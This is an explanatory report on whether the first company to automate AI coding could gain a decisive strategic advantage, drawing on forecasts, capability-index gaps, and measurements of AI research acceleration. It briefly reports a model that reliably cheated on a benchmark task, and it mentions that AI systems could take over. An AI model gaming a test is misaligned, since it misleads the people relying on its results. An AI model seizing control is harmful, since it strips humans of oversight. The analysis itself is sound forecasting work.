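# Does the first developer of human-level coding AI gain a decisive advantage?

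## What is a decisive advantage, and why might coding AI give one?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use it for their own work, especially programming. Some forecasters expect that the first company to automate its programming fully will use its AI programmers to speed up AI research, pull away from every competitor and end up with wealth or power that nobody else could challenge. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this outcome its usual name, a decisive strategic advantage. By his definition, a project has one when its lead in technology and other means is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The term has spread well beyond philosophy. A contributor to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found Silicon Valley's views on AI easier to understand after learning it.

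### The claim as a chain

A good deal has to happen between automated programming and world domination:

1. AI replaces the human programmers at one company.
2. That company's AI research then goes much faster.
3. The company's lead over its rivals grows.
4. The rivals fail to copy what the company has.
5. The company, or its government, turns the lead into profit or power that nobody can later undo.

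It is unclear how much faster research would go. The most extreme possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software, the improved AI makes further improvements faster, and progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips. A modest, steady speed-up would also satisfy the second step but would give weaker support to the third.

A lead can be measured in time or in capability. A clock-time lead is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much more the leader's AI can do than the follower's at the same moment. If everyone's progress doubles in speed, a six-month clock-time lead comes to represent twice as much progress. Capability has no natural unit, so researchers rely on proxies. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, an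 organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

Rivals can copy the leader by hiring its staff, stealing its secrets, or training their own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

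The conclusion follows only if all five steps hold. If each is 80% likely, and the steps are independent, the chance of the whole chain is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. A person can find every step plausible and still expect the story to fail somewhere.

The steps are not independent, though. A very large speed-up in research would make the lead more likely to grow and give rivals less time to copy. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a rough idea of how strong such links might be. In 17% of its runs, progress after the full automation of AI research accelerates at least as sharply as the group's previous model had assumed. Among runs in which a very strong coding AI arrives in 2027, the share is 35%, though the forecasters built some of that correlation into the model. If five steps each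 have an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen could in principle be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how the steps are linked. It is therefore better to estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened.

### What counts as human-level coding AI

Human-level coding AI can do the programming work of a leading AI company's human engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines a more precise milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test compares a hypothetical company that has AI and no human coders with one that has human coders and no AI, so the milestone can be reached without any layoffs. The more exact definition in the AI Futures Project's simulation requires that the AI, placed in the present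 day and using 5% of an AI project's computing power, keep work moving as fast as human coders would without AI.

An AI that has only just reached human level at coding, working alone, gives the company no more speed than human coders gave it before. Any gain at that point comes from having both the AI and the human coders, and later gains come from AI that has improved past human level.

AI 2027, a scenario that the same group published in April 2025, sets a much higher bar, the "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that a company could run as 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, again on 5% of its computing power. Each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 500 research engineers could therefore run 15,000 agents, each doing in one working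 day what takes its best engineer six weeks.

Both milestones cover writing code for experiments, but not choosing what to work on or which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project uses "research taste" to mean the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first superhuman coder would have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a frontier company, but their definition does not require it. Full automation of AI research is a separate milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

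### Why coding in particular

AI research is largely done in code. Engineers at AI companies write the scripts that train models, make existing programs run faster, and build the software that launches experiments and collects the results. AI that automates programming at an AI company can therefore help build its own successor, unlike AI that automates legal work. This is why forecasters single out programming among the jobs that AI might take over.

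Code is also unusually easy to check by machine. A unit test is a small program that runs another program and checks whether the result is correct. With good tests, a developer can let a model attempt a task thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass, without a human reading any of them. Business strategies and research agendas have no comparable test.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 give some idea of how much these checks help. Lifland and Jurkovic considered large software projects with clear instructions and unit tests, and the same projects with no tests and only a vague description of what to deliver. They estimated how long AI would need, at the 2024 rate of progress, to go from handling the first kind to handling the second. Lifland's median estimate was 6 months and Jurkovic's was 3, while a pair of professional forecasters estimated about 18. These are judgments, not measurements,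 and they vary widely, but all the forecasters treated missing feedback as a real obstacle. Automatic checks aren't foolproof either. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped one task from a benchmark of AI research work because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, reliably cheated on it.

Chips are a further limit, because experiments need them as well as code. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding matters less and less as the company runs short of computing power to test its ideas.

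### Four meanings of "winning"

A forecaster who says the first developer will win may mean any of four outcomes. The mildest is a first-mover advantage, a temporary benefit from arriving first. For example, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for about 49 months, by Bostrom's count, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

In a winner-take-all contest, such as a patent race, the first to finish gets nearly all of the prize, however close the runner-up. The prize can still be limited in size and duration. A patent, for example, eventually expires and may secure only a single market.

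*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study by the research institute RAND, proposes a stronger, economic definition. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself until a follower can no longer restore economic balance. Whether the lead is growing matters more than its size, so a company with ten times its rival's income does not qualify if its lead is shrinking. A small lead that compounds may eventually become decisive. An essay on the study, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, adds that the study models income but not military power. Some routes to dominance in the model do not require AI that improves itself, so a leader could still become dominant if an early step in the chain above failed.

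A decisive strategic advantage goes further than any of these, because its holder could stop everyone else from competing at all. Bostrom treats as a separate question whether the leader would use this ability to suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

Evidence for a milder outcome does not establish a stronger one. Two years of enormous profits would show that a company had a first-mover advantage, and perhaps that the market was winner-take-all. But a government might still be able to tax the company, break it up or seize it, and Bostrom thinks a frontrunner might be especially vulnerable to such action.

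### A company's lead and a country's

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He is writing about a contest between countries, the United States and China.

A country's lead and a company's lead can change independently. If two American companies are level with each other and a year ahead of the best Chinese company, the United States has a lead over China, but neither American company has a lead over the other. If one American company is ahead and its methods leak to an American competitor, it loses its advantage but the national lead doesn't change.

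The company that builds the system may also not control it. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to a breakthrough, and points to the Manhattan Project, which scientists and engineers carried out under US military control. If a government succeeded, it would take the fifth step of the chain after the company had completed the first four.

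### From Good to AI 2027

The oldest part of the idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument is about machines overtaking people, which is a separate question from whether one owner of such machines would overtake another.

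Bostrom took it up half a century later, starting from a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, human or machine, that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but after a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain increases the effort going into the next. In one of his illustrations, a system doubles in capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. The example assumes that the system keeps getting easier to improve as it becomes more capable, and nobody knows whether that is true.

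Bostrom then compared the length of this "takeoff", the passage from human level to far above it, with the gaps in past technology races. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher, the nearest follower arrived between 1 and 60 months after the leader. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

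The cases in between depend on the shape of the curve. Suppose a project has a six-month lead and needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. It would get there three months before its follower reached the crossover. But Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, observed in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the project.

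Bostrom was unsure who would do all this, and could not rule out a lone hacker. AI 2027 specifies a leading company, a mechanism and dates. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, summarises it as follows. Agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to boost AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of that year in an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence follows by early 2028.

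### The view that rivals stay close

The economist Robin Hanson rejected the idea of one project leaving the rest of the world behind. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), on the blog Overcoming Bias, he compared it to a medieval blacksmith forging "an industry" alone. He argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separately refined mental modules. To out-innovate everyone else, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules, while everyone else was also innovating as hard as they could.

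Parts of Hanson's argument are now dated. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and the scenario he criticized involved a small project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, which does not describe today's leading AI companies. His point about feedback holds up better. If better software helps rivals write better software nearly as much as it helps the leader, everyone speeds up and the leader gains little advantage over them.

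Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In Grace's reading group, he calculated that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would still produce only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very quickly, especially if almost no one expected it, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

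Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that such a surprise is unlikely. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. That AI would bring growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the system that comes after it. The owner of the best system would therefore face many others that were nearly as good. Christiano called this a "slow" takeoff, by which he meant that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. That would still be far faster than any growth on record.

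Even people who accept smooth progress disagree about how it affects a lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of smooth progress for the sake of argument and still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain such an advantage.

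## How far ahead is the leading developer today?

Whether one company could go through a takeoff alone depends partly on its lead when progress starts to accelerate. On public tests, the leading AI companies are close together. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in mid-November 2026. The best Chinese and open-weight models were about four to seven months behind on most measurements from 2026, though the gap varies a good deal with the test and the method.

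### How the index works

A single benchmark is a poor ruler for AI progress, because it stops separating models once the best of them answer nearly everything correctly. The ECI gets round this by linking many benchmarks of different difficulty. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method, which comes from the statistics of educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is then

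expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 about 88%, and a model at 170 about 98%. Above that, scores barely differ, so comparing models requires harder benchmarks. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

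The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, METR's time horizon roughly doubled with every 5-point gain, so a model 5 points ahead could handle tasks about twice as long. That relationship may have changed since.

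Small differences in score may also be noise. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, describe a new version of the method that gives the probability that one model is better than another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 in October 2026, but the new method gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166. A three-point lead is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model is better, while a lead of a fraction of a point is weak evidence.

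### Turning points into months

To express a gap in months, one needs to know how fast scores rise. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this feature the rate was about 6 points a year. The conversion is

months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points per year

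A 5-point gap equals 4.3 months of progress at the newer rate and 10 months at the older one. If progress speeds up again, the same gap will equal fewer months.

Another way to measure the lead is to find when the leader reached the follower's current score. But companies release models every few weeks or months, so usually no earlier model has exactly that score. The choice of method matters a lot for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI scored it at 157.3, between the scores of two OpenAI models that had each set a record earlier that year.

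| Method | Kimi K3's lag on release |
|---|---|
| Time since the next record holder above it (GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March) | 4.4 months |
| Time since the next record holder below it (GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February) | 5.3 months |
| Time since the trend line for record holders passed 157.3 (about 10 February) | 5.1 months |
| Gap of 5.15 points to the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 14 points a year | 4.4 months |
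| Distance between fitted trend lines for American and Chinese models | 6.1 months |

The first four rows are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and dates. Counting from the model that scored just above Kimi K3 makes the lag too short, because Kimi K3 had not yet reached that model's score. Counting from the model just below makes the lag too long, because Kimi K3 had already passed it. The last row is scaling01's estimate, which uses a slightly lower preliminary score. When two trend lines are compared, Kimi K3 is only one point on the Chinese line, so an unusually good release barely narrows the gap. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they show whether a gap is growing or shrinking, but concedes that they can hide a real change of pace.

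All five methods measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas a clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower keeps moving along the leader's path at the leader's old speed. scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that went to selected partners in April 2026 and that scaling01 put at about 161. On the overall Chinese trend, that would happen in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. On their own trends, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, would match it in late December 2026, after eight or nine months. These figures are extrapolations, but they are well above the backward estimates for the same two countries. Much of the difference arises because Mythos Preview was so far above Kimi K3 that it had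 no effect on the backward estimate.

### How long leaders have stayed in front

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the highest ECI score for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, a little over three months from December 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top position has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

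Companies hold the lead for longer than the seven-week figure suggests, because a company that replaces its own best model is still ahead. Eight of the 17 changes of top model in Epoch AI's dated scores were from one OpenAI model to another. From the end of February 2024 to early June 2026, OpenAI had the top public model about 80% of the time, including three unbroken runs of roughly six or seven months. Google led twice, for 16 and 23 days.

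But OpenAI's lead was often slight. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.0. That gap equals about one month of progress at the current rate. Several changes of leader were also too close to be certain. When Anthropic took the lead in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was only 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 90% uncertainty range for each model was about six points wide. Even when GPT-4 lost the lead is uncertain, because Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points.

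A company can stay first for half a year without getting far ahead. A decisive advantage depends more on the size of the lead than on how long it lasts, and since GPT-4 the gaps among the top companies have mostly been small.

By October 2026 three companies were close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scored Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. The three-point gap corresponds to about two and a half months.

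### Four months ahead for eight days

The following month gives a good example of how misleading a gap in months can be. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174, five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year,

12 × 5 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 months

The jump was also large compared with the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models predicted a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range. Bogaart and colleagues noted that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but called the score "just one data point".

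OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two models were roughly tied at the top of the index.

Anthropic's capability lead was about five points, which the field normally takes about four months to gain. Its lead in time, at least among public models, was about a week. OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 Astra well under way when Fable 5.2 appeared, but this wasn't visible in the public scores. Converting points to months therefore describes the size of a jump, but it is a poor guide to how long a rival will take to match it.

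To extend its lead, the leader needs to use its better AI before the others have something equally good. Eight days would leave very little time for that, but the true interval could have been longer or shorter, since staff at both companies had their models before release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models were helping the company's engineers with software migrations before release. OpenAI may have been doing the same with its model.

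### Open-weight and Chinese models

The gap between closed and open-weight models is wider and more stable. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models overall by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points. Epoch AI put the lag for January to late May 2026 at four months and 8 points.

The extra month is weak evidence of a change between the two studies, because the choice of test shifts the estimate by more than that. For the 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better. This test favored the open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.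 When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives almost seven months.

American companies have built every model that has held the top score on the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap followed the release of GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed for 14 months, until May 2024.

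The Chinese lag was seven months, while the open-weight lag over nearly the same period was three months, even though most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference is due to Meta, an American company that published some of the best open-weight models in 2024. Much of the rest is probably due to a stricter test in the comparison between countries, which counted a Chinese model as equal to an American one only if it came within one point.

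Applying the same method to Epoch AI's later scores gives a rough estimate of China's lag in 2026. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.6. The American record was last within a point of that score in December 2025, so China was 7.1 months behind. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months, close to the smallest that Epoch AI had found in the previous three years.

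A gap measured from release to release grows by one day every day until the follower publishes something, and then it drops, so China did not actually gain almost three months overnight. By this measure, China will seem to be falling behind just before a big Chinese release and to have nearly caught up just after it. An average over a year or more is safer, although it will be slow to show a real change.

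In autumn 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap for cybersecurity alone. The leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a version of the index made from security benchmarks, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the security scores rest on only a few tests, but the result is close to the seven-month average for Chinese models and to the stricter estimate for open-weight ones.

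### Is the picture the same for coding?

A general index covers mathematics, science questions and much else, but the argument about human-level coding AI depends on who leads in programming. The company that leads the index does not always lead in programming.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index when it came out, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's score later rose to 169 as more test results came in. But Anthropic was ahead in software engineering, the skill most relevant to automating AI research. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software engineering benchmarks and Astra scored 164.

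A newer test gives yet another order. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, collected 100 programming tasks from practising engineers, who based them on 87 real open-source projects. A typical solution changes several hundred lines of code. Seven models attempted every task five times, with these average scores:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.7% |
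| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 | Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI | 32–34% |

Opus 5.5 and Astra are statistically tied. But Fable 5.1, which beat Astra on Epoch AI's coding index, is 17 percentage points behind Astra here. One possible reason is that Pigott chose the final tasks for being hard for current frontier models, which can hurt some models more than others. Because two reasonable coding tests rank Fable 5.1 and Astra in opposite orders, a narrow lead on a single coding benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better. On both tests, Anthropic and OpenAI were close together.

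The leaders were a long way ahead of the others in Pigott's test. The two Chinese models got about half the leaders' score, but so did the American model Grok 4.6. There is no good way to convert these percentages into a lead in months, because the test is new and has no scores for earlier models.

The coding gap looked much smaller in July, when Kimi K3 came out. scaling01 judged its coding comparable to that of the leading American models. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 were the two best models on KernelBench, which tests how well models write fast code for AI chips. Faster code lets AI researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Pigott did not test Kimi K3, so it might have done better than the other Chinese models. Alternatively, public coding benchmarks may overstate the ability of models whose developers have prepared them for those tests.

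### What the public scores miss

Training models to do well on benchmarks is probably the best-documented source of bias in these comparisons. A developer can raise a model's score on a popular benchmark by training it on similar material, without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and takes this as a reason to think the true gap between them is larger than measured.

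Kimi K3 fits this pattern. scaling01 found it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on its own list. But 24 of the 35 tested either vision or agent tasks, and none was a serious test of mathematics. Depending on which of these results a reader uses, China could appear level, one month behind or more than half a year behind.

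Models that companies keep to themselves are harder to assess because outsiders cannot measure them. Mythos Preview is one of the few cases with known dates. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If that version was already as good as the later one, which is uncertain, they had a model that scored about 161 when the best public model scored 156, which would have put them about four months ahead of anything the public could use.

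In late April, Anthropic had a model about as strong as OpenAI's best public model, but had released it only to selected partners. Anthropic's best public model scored 155.9 to OpenAI's 161.7, which made Anthropic look five months behind. OpenAI may also have had a better model that it had not released.

Unreleased models make every comparison between closed developers less certain, without clearly favouring any of them. Public scores probably understate the lead of the top closed companies over open-weight models, because those companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this, and that their next models would end the talk of China catching up. scaling01 also guessed that longer safety testing at American companies could hide another month of their lead.

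A company seeking a decisive advantage would have a reason to keep its best AI for its own researchers. Its lead would then grow without appearing in the public index, which might even show the company falling behind. A narrow gap between public models is good evidence that the developers can build similar systems, but much weaker evidence about what each of them has at a given moment.

Scores also leave out cost. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first for intelligence out of 74 models, with 65 points on its index against a median of 40. The model was tested at its most thorough setting, where it was also the most expensive in the comparison. Each task cost about $26.50 and took about 44 minutes. A company short of chips could not run many copies at that setting, so a rival with a slightly weaker but much cheaper model might get more research done.

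Finally, a lead on tests may not carry over to actual jobs. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as drafting short research reports and building interactive data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed about equally well, as their benchmark scores suggested, but that no model could reliably meet Epoch AI's standards. The best closed models were good at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, so the practical gap between them and the leaders may be wider than four or six months implies. Hong repeated the exercise in November with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the index, but they still did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets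 for its employees.

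## How much does automated coding speed up AI research?

A lead of weeks or months could grow much larger if automated coding greatly sped up the leader's research. The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Evaluators who had worked inside the company concluded that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Coding is only part of research, so even perfect AI programmers would leave plenty of slow work. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

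### How close is human-level coding AI?

Human-level coding AI is close on tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, in autumn 2028.

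The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level, because many of the human completion times behind them are rough. When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between individual testers, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become anything from 12 to 62 hours.

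OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at real work instead of test tasks. It estimates that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not of all research. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the figures may understate the progress.

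Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Writing that code is programming, so AI has not yet taken over all of the coding even at a leading company.

Researchers have kept using AI despite the low success rates. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used $23,000 a day.

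By Anthropic's broader measure, AI did 26% of the company's internal AI research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the projection with approval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI). The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI already does.

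METR's November tests give good reason to doubt that assumption. They also covered work that calls for judgment, and models were weaker at it than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by these results, but thought a fuller picture would take much more work.

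Results from two kinds of task are weak evidence, and grading philosophy is very different from AI research. But designing evaluations is a regular part of an AI researcher's job, so the first result suggests that some of the remaining work will be harder to automate.

### Forecasts for the Automated Coder

At the end of 2025, the median date that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave for the Automated Coder was late 2029. By April 2026, it was mid-2028. One reason he and his colleagues gave was that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought, so he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, he also reduced the time horizon required for the Automated Coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one.

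The larger change came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it is likely to arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic was already about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Since programming is part of AI research, a company that automated all its research in 2027 would also have automated its programming by then.

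If METR's time-horizon trend continues steadily, it will reach one working year in autumn 2028 at a 50% success rate, and later at 80%. The new forecasts of a date in 2027 therefore depend on progress speeding up further, and much of the evidence for that comes from a single assessment of one company.

Paul Christiano has also changed his mind. In 2018 he argued that AI would improve without sudden jumps. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The two views are compatible, since even his "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards.

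### Will anyone be recognisably first?

People probably won't recognize human-level coding AI when it first arrives, because AI is taking over programming task by task and companies use different milestones to measure progress. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Automated Coder milestone is even harder to observe, because it depends on a hypothetical choice that no company faces.

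Anthropic's experience shows that it can be hard to tell whether such a threshold has been crossed, even for a company that has defined it in writing. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version of the document, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

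Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks it already has, based on the public version of METR's findings (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models from mid-July had plausibly crossed a separate early-warning threshold.

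If Anthropic and its inspectors cannot agree on which month it crossed its own threshold, outsiders have little chance of knowing whether it did so before OpenAI. The two companies' public models were roughly equal in mid-November, and a claim to have been first would rest on data that neither publishes.

### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with five weeks of programming and five of everything else, such as choosing the question, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If programming becomes instant, the project still takes five weeks, so research goes only twice as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

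speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of research time that goes to coding, and s is how many times faster the coding becomes.

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 2× faster | 10× faster | 30× faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 1.9× | 2× |
| 80% | 1.7× | 3.6× | 4.4× | 5× |
| 95% | 1.9× | 6.9× | 12.2× | 20× |

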